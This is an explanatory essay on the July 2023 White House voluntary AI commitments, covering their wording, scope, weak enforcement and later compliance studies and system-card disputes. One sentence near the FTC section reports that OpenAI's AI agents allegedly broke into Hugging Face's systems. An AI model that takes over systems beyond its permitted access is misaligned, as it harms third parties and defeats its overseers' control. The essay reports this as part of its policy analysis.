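# The July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments and the case against self-regulation

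## What seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on how they would test, protect and describe their most powerful models. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more signed over the following year or so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, calls these the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. They are a plain case of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

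### Why the White House asked for promises

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the spring of 2023, Americans were worrying about plagiarism and lost jobs, and Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, had begun to think they should worry more. In *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from late 2023, Reed said it was necessary to guard against AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not".

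Reed had no statute to rely on because Congress had passed no law regulating AI models, and a federal privacy bill had failed in 2022. When the companies came to the White House in July, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had promised an AI bill but not yet introduced one (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*).

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) readout lists three topics of discussion: openness about AI systems, ways to check that they are safe, and protection against attackers. These topics returned in July as the headings "trust", "safety" and "security". According to the profile of Reed, officials told the executives to return in a month with ideas for rules for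 their own industry, and Reed's office then wrote the document with the companies, so the wording is partly their own.

The White House released the promises in two forms. The fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes each promise in two or three sentences. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has a one-page preamble and about three pages of commitments. Where the two differ, the full text's commitments are usually narrower.

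### Safety

The first commitment is to red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. Companies promised to do this with their own staff and with independent experts, for all major public releases of models within scope, and to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design or acquire a weapon
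- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

They also promised to fund research on making models harder to misuse and easier to interpret, and to publish their red-teaming procedures.

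This is one of the more detailed promises, and most of the detail concerns what to look for. The text sets no standard for how much testing is enough and specifies no finding that would oblige a company to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien noticed these gaps at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a close reading for the research organisation GovAI. They wrote that nothing required a company to show the results to senior staff before they decided on a release, or to give outside experts the near-final model instead of an earlier version that might still change. The fact sheet promises testing "before their release", but the first commitment in the full text lacks those words.

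It was also unclear who the outside testers would be. *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, gives only one concrete example. Some of the companies were to open their systems to attack at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August.

In the heading of the second commitment, companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information on risks, dangerous new abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The body is firmer in requiring each company to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. But it says only that the forum "can facilitate" information sharing, so a company could keep this promise by joining a forum where no information is shared.

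On 26 July 2023, five days after the commitments were announced, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set out plans for safety research, best practices and "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information between companies and governments. Membership was open only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Inflection is not among the six members on a later list, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The forum did not announce its "first-of-its-kind" information-sharing agreement until 28 March 2025, twenty months after its founding, according to the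 Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*.

### Security

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. In the third commitment, companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. The wording is about as firm as any in the document. Companies "will" do this, and it "includes" limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment, though each company could decide how secure was suitable.

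The promise covers theft and leaks. It doesn't apply to a company that chooses to publish its weights, as Meta had already done with some of its most advanced models. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but Ee and O'Brien found no explanation of how a company should make that decision. This didn't surprise them, because the seven companies disagreed so widely on the question.

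The fourth commitment was to reward outsiders for finding flaws. A company had to set up bounties, contests or prizes for its systems covered by the commitments, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty (a standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws). Large software companies commonly run bug bounties already, so the commitment required little of them and was easy for outsiders to check.

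### Trust

The fact sheet and the full text differ most on the fifth commitment, which covers marking AI-generated content. In the fact sheet, the companies promise that users will "know when content is AI generated", but in the full text the promise applies only to audio and visual content. Text from ChatGPT, which had set off much of the worry about AI, did not have to be marked. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitment therefore did not address text-based disinformation, and could not tell whether text was left out for technical or more political reasons.

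For sound and images, companies could use watermarks, provenance data or both. A watermark is a signal built into the content that software can later detect. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from and whether AI made it. Either had to identify the service or model that produced the content, but did not have to identify the user. Companies also promised to provide a tool for people to check whether a piece of content came from their system, and to work with other firms and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

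The promise to mark AI-generated content did not cover content that people can readily tell from reality (presumably a cartoon, for example) or content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. Existing image generators were also exempt, because the promise applied only to systems within scope that a company introduced after it had developed its marking method. There was no deadline for developing that method, so a slow company would not have had to mark anything until it had one.

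Public reporting, the sixth commitment, is the one that lets outsiders judge some of the others. For every significant new public release in scope, a company had to publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limitations, and the uses for which it is and isn't suitable. Such a report usually takes the form of a system card, also called a model card, which a company publishes with a model. According to the full text it "should include":

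- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is fit for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing by which the company judged the model fit for release

The duty to publish is clear enough, but nobody defined "significant". There are good reasons not to publish instructions for misuse, but the exception for dangerous capabilities makes the company the sole judge of what the public may learn about the most serious risks. The company also did not have to publish the report on the day of release.

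The last two commitments are even looser. In the seventh, companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks, and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. When Wang and colleagues later had to turn this into yes-or-no questions, they asked what would count as satisfactory protection of children. In the eighth, companies promised to support AI research on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, to back education and training, and to help citizens understand the technology. Most of the seven companies probably had commercial reasons to do much of this anyway.

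### Which models the promises covered

A line near the top of the full text limits the scope of the commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That means more powerful than any model already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Those commitments therefore covered no model on sale in July 2023. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also read the line as a promise about the next generation.

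The commitments don't define "overall more powerful" or include a test for it. It's also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day a new model came out. If it meant July 2023, every later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals would count, but if it meant the release day, only a model that took the overall lead would.

Within two months, the White House changed which models the commitments covered. On 12 September 2023, its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the best its own maker has produced. One likely reason for the change is that few of the eight were in a position to build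 a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the July wording would have bound them to very little.

Inflection shows the difference. In November 2023 the company finished training a new language model, and Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) presented it as the second most capable in the world. On Inflection's own account, then, GPT-4 was still ahead. Under the July wording, which Inflection had signed, Inflection-2 was out of scope on either reading of "current", and the company owed it no red-teaming, no public report and no special protection of its weights. But Inflection also described the model as "substantially more capable" than its predecessor, Inflection-1, and that puts it squarely inside the September wording. (The same announcement contains an assurance that the safety team was evaluating the company's models rigorously, and a boast that Inflection had been the first to sign the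 July commitments. The company was at least claiming to do more than the July text required of it.)

The September text is wider in scope but less strict in places. Companies now had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence in the introduction recognises that companies have different responsibilities. That made some sense for a more mixed group, and Wang and colleagues observe that a promise to protect model weights is a poor fit for a company that largely doesn't develop models. Neither the September text nor the announcement makes clear whether the new wording also applied to the first seven companies.

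Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), does not specify which version of the commitments Apple accepted.

### How long the promises last, and who checks

The companies "intend" their promises to hold until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause sets no end date and doesn't tie the promises to Biden's time in office. It leaves open whether a state law would count, whether a rule on one of the eight subjects would end only that promise or all eight, and who would decide.

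The administration presented the promises as a precursor to law, not a substitute for it. The preamble describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September announcement calls them a "bridge to government action". An executive order built on them in October 2023.

The text provides no way to check whether a company has kept its promises. It includes no deadlines, no monitor and no penalty for a company that does nothing. Wang and colleagues add that public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies agreed to make their conduct public, so a signatory could in principle honour most of the others without outsiders being able to tell. Critics raised the lack of accountability on the day of the announcement. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we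 have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and immediately added that "we do need legislation".

Davis Wright Tremaine identified one possible way to enforce the commitments. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bars unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as a possible breach. This approach works best when the promise is specific. The commission could perhaps build a case over a missing report for a model plainly in scope, but it would probably find it much harder to act against a company that had committed "generally" to protecting children.

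## The 2023 dispute over whether voluntary promises could work

Few people in the summer of 2023 argued that the promises were enough on their own. The White House had called them a first step, and many critics did too before listing what was missing. People mainly disagreed about what the promises could achieve while there was no law, and how soon Congress was likely to pass one.

### Deadlines, audits and consequences

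Five days after the announcement, Tech Policy Press published *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) by David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute. They gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but found the document vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They argued that without target dates, companies in fierce competition had little reason to prioritize openness.

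Morar and Trivedi also objected to the small role of civil society, meaning advocates and academics outside the industry. The companies had agreed to consult them only when developing safety standards, and only at the companies' discretion. The commitments under the heading "trust" don't mention consultation, though Morar and Trivedi thought it essential there. Outsiders might be left reacting to reports the companies had already released.

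Morar and Trivedi wanted companies to set target dates for watermarks and public reports, and to accept interim reporting, independent audits and monitoring. Companies and civil society would agree on and jointly enforce the consequences for a company that missed its own standards. They wanted these measures to accompany legislation, including a federal privacy law.

Morar and Trivedi conceded that so much consultation might slow everything down, but expected it to produce more credible standards for later laws to build on. A harder problem is that their remedy is also voluntary, and needs the consent of companies that had just helped to write a text with no deadlines, audits or penalties. They appealed to the companies' self-interest, arguing that "toothless self-regulation" would anger Congress and might lead to badly designed laws. That threat only works if companies expect Congress to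 act, and Morar and Trivedi thought that legislation "may be a long time coming".

In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), published by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called on Congress and federal regulators to set "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". This would solve the enforcement problem, but it offers nothing for the years in which Congress passes no law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, suggested how promises might help bring about a law. In tweets quoted by Common Dreams (2023), he wrote that voluntary efforts help show that guardrails are not "the end of the world or even the end of innovation". A company that has publicly promised to test its models and report on them will find it harder to tell Congress that such duties are unworkable.

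### Proving that a company kept its word

Tim Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, applauded the commitments but wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary, he wrote that there is a big difference, especially in security, between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. A company could restrict access to its model weights and run an insider-threat programme, and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders would see the same promise from a company with much better defences. Publishing the details could help attackers, so the proof would probably have to go to an auditor or a government body, and the commitments provided for neither.

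Fist also gave one of the better reasons for taking the promises seriously. The seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, so an agreement among a few companies could cover most of the field. He thought a similar agreement on narrower AI systems would be "near impossible", because far more companies can build them.

But an agreement among a few companies is fragile if one of them can undo the others' work. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called the line on releasing model weights "a gaping hole". Once a company publishes the weights, other people can remove the model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 models that week, and Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one was online within a day.

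### Promising what the companies already did

Another objection was that the companies had promised little that was new. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in a 2023 note that the companies already red-teamed their models before release. Several also published some information about their models but withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. The firm asked whether the commitments would make them publish more than they wanted to.

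Companies can abandon existing practices, though. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Tech Policy Press, 31 July 2023), Brandie Nonnecke, then director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that technology companies had cut trust and safety staff first during the recent layoffs, that research had dwindled, and that new charges and limits had made it harder for outside researchers to get data. A public promise makes such cuts more embarrassing. This matters most for work that costs money and earns none, such as outside testing, and much less for guarding model weights, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

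### Speed

Castro and Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended the commitments in a July 2023 statement as "soft law", or agreed rules without legal force. They argued that AI was developing fast and that governments can create and refine soft law much faster than statutes. They wanted the European Union to follow the American example and avoid "heavy-handed" rules such as its proposed AI Act.

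They were right that soft law is quick, as the White House's September revision showed. But neither version bound a company that had not agreed to it. Soft law is quick partly because nobody has to be outvoted, which also makes it unlikely to include anything its signatories strongly oppose.

Nonnecke defended the commitments, granting that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late" but arguing that they "may well be the strongest possible steps" in a country where party politics often blocks AI laws. Morar and Trivedi also expected a long wait for legislation, but concluded that the promises needed to be much stronger as a result.

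### The First Amendment and the sharing of information

Nonnecke also argued that voluntary disclosure avoids a First Amendment problem. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public might be struck down, or at least face years of litigation.

Her example was a Maryland law on political advertising, passed after Russian interference in the 2016 election. It required websites with paid political advertisements and at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who had bought each advertisement and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspection. The Washington Post, The Baltimore Sun and other news publishers sued, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit sided with them in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr.* (2019).

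Nonnecke wrote that the law "was struck down", but the ruling was narrower. The court upheld a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order based on the publishers' likely success, and considered the law only as it applied to them. Among other objections, the judges said the law singled out political speech, interfered with newspapers and made political advertisements less profitable to carry than other advertisements. They declined to "expound upon the wide world of social media".

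A law requiring an AI developer to publish its safety tests would not normally involve political speech or the press, so the Maryland case is weak evidence that a company would win a challenge to such a law. Part of the court's reasoning still applies, because the court treated compelled statements of fact, like compelled opinions, as a burden on speech. A company could therefore plausibly challenge the law, and voluntary disclosure avoids that dispute.

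Voluntary disclosures may also be less useful than Nonnecke hoped. She acknowledged that companies have "significant financial incentives" to present their systems in a favourable light. She also read the text as a commitment to tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the companies had promised much less than general access for researchers.

She also argued that the commitments would encourage secretive rivals to share what they knew about common risks, and pointed to the newly founded Frontier Model Forum. The forum was a real and quick result, but its information-sharing agreement came twenty months later.

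### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The critics mainly complained that nothing enforced the commitments. Nonnecke replied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already act against deceptive companies, and that the promised tests and reports would produce documents the agency could use as evidence. The law firm Kelley Drye had made the legal case in more detail on 25 July, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023).

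The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

Senior figures from each company affirmed the promises in public, and some companies repeated them on their websites. According to the Kelley Drye post, the FTC can act on a promise to consumers wherever a company makes it, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States.

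It is much harder to show that a vague promise is false than a specific claim. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company allegedly claimed to have developed the tool on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned mainly to classify academic writing. Investigators can check the company's claim against the training data, whereas almost any research programme would satisfy a promise to "prioritise" research on societal risks.

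The Kelley Drye post concedes that such words leave "wiggle room", but argues that the FTC could enforce some promises immediately, including those on testing and public reporting. Even these would mostly be enforceable against companies that did nothing. A company would break its promise by releasing a model in scope with no outside testing, but it could argue that it had complied if it gave one expert an afternoon with the model.

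The post's best answer is that the FTC judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer, not by what it would mean to "a contracts lawyer". This could matter for marking AI-generated content, where the White House fact sheet made a broader promise than the full text. But the White House issued the fact sheet, so the FTC would have to show that the company itself had created the broader impression.

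Materiality would also be a problem for some of the promises. A parent might well choose a chatbot because its maker promised to protect children, but few customers are likely to choose one because of how the company guards its model weights.

Nonnecke's point about evidence doesn't remove these difficulties, because records of careless testing help to prove deception only if the company had promised, or at least implied, careful testing. The vagueness that critics disliked therefore also weakens the defenders' main route to enforcement. Relying on deception claims also discourages companies from making exact promises, since these carry greater legal risk. Microsoft, for example, added a commitment on its website to follow a federal framework for managing AI risks, which gave the FTC more to hold it to.

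The International Center for Law & Economics described a similar effect in its 2026 *Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, which concerned the accuracy of chatbots. It observed that the FTC may have no viable deception case against major AI providers because they expressly warn users that answers may be wrong.

Kelley Drye predicted in a post that the FTC would "probably" find ways to enforce the commitments. As far as the public record shows, the FTC had brought no case based on them by December 2026. Its consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI began before the companies made their promises and concerned privacy and false statements about people. DiResta's August 2026 review of recent AI cases covers false claims about products and earnings, and none of the cases he describes is based on the July 2023 commitments.

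EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. It took its standards from four documents that it listed as "established public policies" on AI: the OECD's AI principles, a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, the federal risk framework and Biden's executive order of October 2023. It did not list the July 2023 commitments.

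The commission's priorities have also changed. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the commission to review investigations begun under Biden so that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta finds that the FTC still pursues companies for false claims about what their AI products can do, so the legal route remains open in principle.

State governments have nearly identical powers, as the Kelley Drye post pointed out, and two have used them against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, accuses the company of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. California sued in November, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI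 misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. A court can compare those claims with what the company did, which is much harder with most of the July 2023 promises. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

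## Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House appointed nobody to check on the promises, so the first checks came from journalists, around the first anniversary in July 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and public reporting. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own brief answers.

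Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told the publication that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties but would not pay for jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. The commitment was meant to reward reports of "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", so these exclusions defeated much of its purpose. Stein-Perlman still thought the wording was so vague that such a bounty "arguably complies".

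The promise to test whether models can copy themselves is more explicit, and Microsoft and Meta seem to have fallen short of it. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company didn't specifically test for self-replication but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to it. Those tests are reasonable, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, finishing in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Even if this is true, OpenAI probably still complied with the text of the commitments, which sets no minimum amount of testing.

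### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

In 2025 Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check of all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, yes-or-no questions taken from the White House text. They used only evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, policies and blog posts. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

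The researchers call this substantial agreement, but since about half the answers were yes, two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Two careful readers often couldn't agree on whether a company had shown that it kept its word, and the researchers attribute much of this disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. (Different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%, but the final table awards 256 points out of 480, which is 53.3%.)

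| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance data | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17%, or 23% with automatic marks for Palantir | 1 (Palantir) | 10 |

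The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the first group took the promises more seriously. Inflection, one of its members, scored only 36.7%. The other six, which are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places. They are mostly very large companies or specialists in frontier models, with more staff to write policies and more reason to publish them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better.

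The scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero for red-teaming because it disclosed too little about them. A company with good but secret practices would score badly, while one that wrote persuasively about mediocre practices could score well. Wang and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that the promises were public and the companies say they support transparency. A low score comes closest to showing a broken promise when it is for public reporting, the only commitment that required publication.

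The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a progress report after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell new practices from old ones.

Some of the companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, but these are not always reliable. Meta counted its public documents on its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit for that only if a company shared something beyond what it had already published. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Critics can use the page as a starting point, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

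### System cards that came late

Companies averaged 64% for public reporting, but they scored much higher for describing their models than for reporting on risks and testing. They earned 86% of the available points for capabilities, limitations and uses, and 35% for safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, and fifteen listed unsuitable or forbidden uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Five got the point for publishing adversarial testing results, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got both points.

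Amazon reported that it had used human, automated, internal and external red-teaming on its Nova models but didn't publish the results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC had complained to Transformer that, for companies in general, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming".

The study's cut-off came before the best-known dispute over a missing system card. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, saying that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that the model almost certainly fell within the July 2023 commitments. If Google's claim was right, the model was in scope even on the narrow July wording. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

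Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model, and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "generally available". The longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The commitments set no deadline for a report, which supports Google's claim. Google also called the model a "preview", and could argue that the full release was still to come. But the public could already use the model, and the commitment applies to public releases. If a company can avoid the duty by calling a model a preview, the promise does little to help people in the weeks when they are deciding whether to rely on the model.

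In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

Other signatories were late or brief too. Nolan and Kahn reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after the tool's release. Critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 short and thin. OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This defence fits the commitments fairly well, since neither the July nor the September wording covers a model weaker than its maker's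 best existing model, however many people use it.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over which model Google had released. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

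A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people had therefore been using a frontier model with no published card for seven days. The jump in the score and the timing make this plausible, but Google had not confirmed it. Even if it's true, the delay was much shorter than the three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

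### Red-teaming that outsiders can't inspect

Wang and colleagues found public evidence of adequate internal red-teaming at seven of the sixteen companies and of external red-teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every risk on the White House list. Amazon missed it because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or for the effects of connecting a model to tools. Microsoft and Meta also missed it, which is consistent with what Transformer had reported five months before the cut-off.

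A point for external red-teaming is weak evidence of thorough testing. Scale AI earned one by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a group event. Microsoft and Amazon, which almost certainly have far larger testing operations, got none.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro case shows how little a company can disclose about outside testers and still claim to have kept its word. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, records that the first version of the model card didn't mention external testing. On 28 April 2025 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It didn't name any until August, when it told Nolan, in reply to the letter, that the testers of its models included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told Time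 magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the public release on 25 March.

None of this clearly breaks the July 2023 commitments. They require companies to draw on independent experts, but not to name the experts or show when the work took place, which are the details the lawmakers asked for.

### Watermarks

Watermarks and provenance data had the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%, but half the companies got full marks automatically because their main models don't produce sound or images. Anthropic, for example, received all four points without having to mark anything. The eight companies that do make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Most of their shortfall comes from Apple, which scored zero.

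The result was good partly because the companies had a shared technical standard to adopt. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose Content Credentials attach provenance data to a file. Amazon put a watermark in every image and video from its Nova models and offered a way to detect it. OpenAI built a tool that estimates how likely an image is to have come from its image generator, DALL-E 3.

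This is probably the best case for voluntary promises in the study. The commitment named a concrete product, companies could build it without delaying a model, and an outsider could see whether it existed. But Wang and colleagues gave points for having a marking system and a detection tool, and didn't test either. They credited Adobe partly for an app in which creators can choose to attach credentials to their work. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that someone who sees an AI-generated picture online will learn that it's AI-generated. For that to happen, the mark has to survive editing and reposting, and the website or app has to check for it and display the result.

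### Bug bounties and model weights

The 34.4% average for bug bounties is probably too low. Companies could choose between a new scheme and an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored the two options separately, so a company that did only one received half the points. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each lost a point this way. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies complied, including all seven July signatories.

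The researchers may have been too generous about what the bounties covered. They gave OpenAI a point for expanding its programme to include problems with its models, citing the company's 2023 announcement, but Transformer reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. If Transformer was right and nothing changed by the end of 2024, OpenAI should lose the point, which would leave it tied with Anthropic for first place. The researchers also gave Microsoft full marks, although its bounty excluded jailbreaks when Transformer looked at it.

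Security of model weights had the lowest average score, but the published figures conflict. The abstract gives 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero, while the text and the final table give 22.9%. The figures differ because of how they treat Palantir. The final table gives it full marks automatically because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. The abstract counts it among those scoring zero. The lower figure is the better guide, since Palantir's full marks aren't evidence that it protected anything.

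OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats. These low scores are weak evidence of poor security, because a sensible company wouldn't describe its defences in full. Still, at least one company disclosed something for each of the three measures, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

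### Promises too loose to fail, or to keep

Every signatory got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, for agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models for risk assessment.

The researchers credited seven companies with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. This looks generous, since the forum's information-sharing agreement came three months after the study's cut-off.

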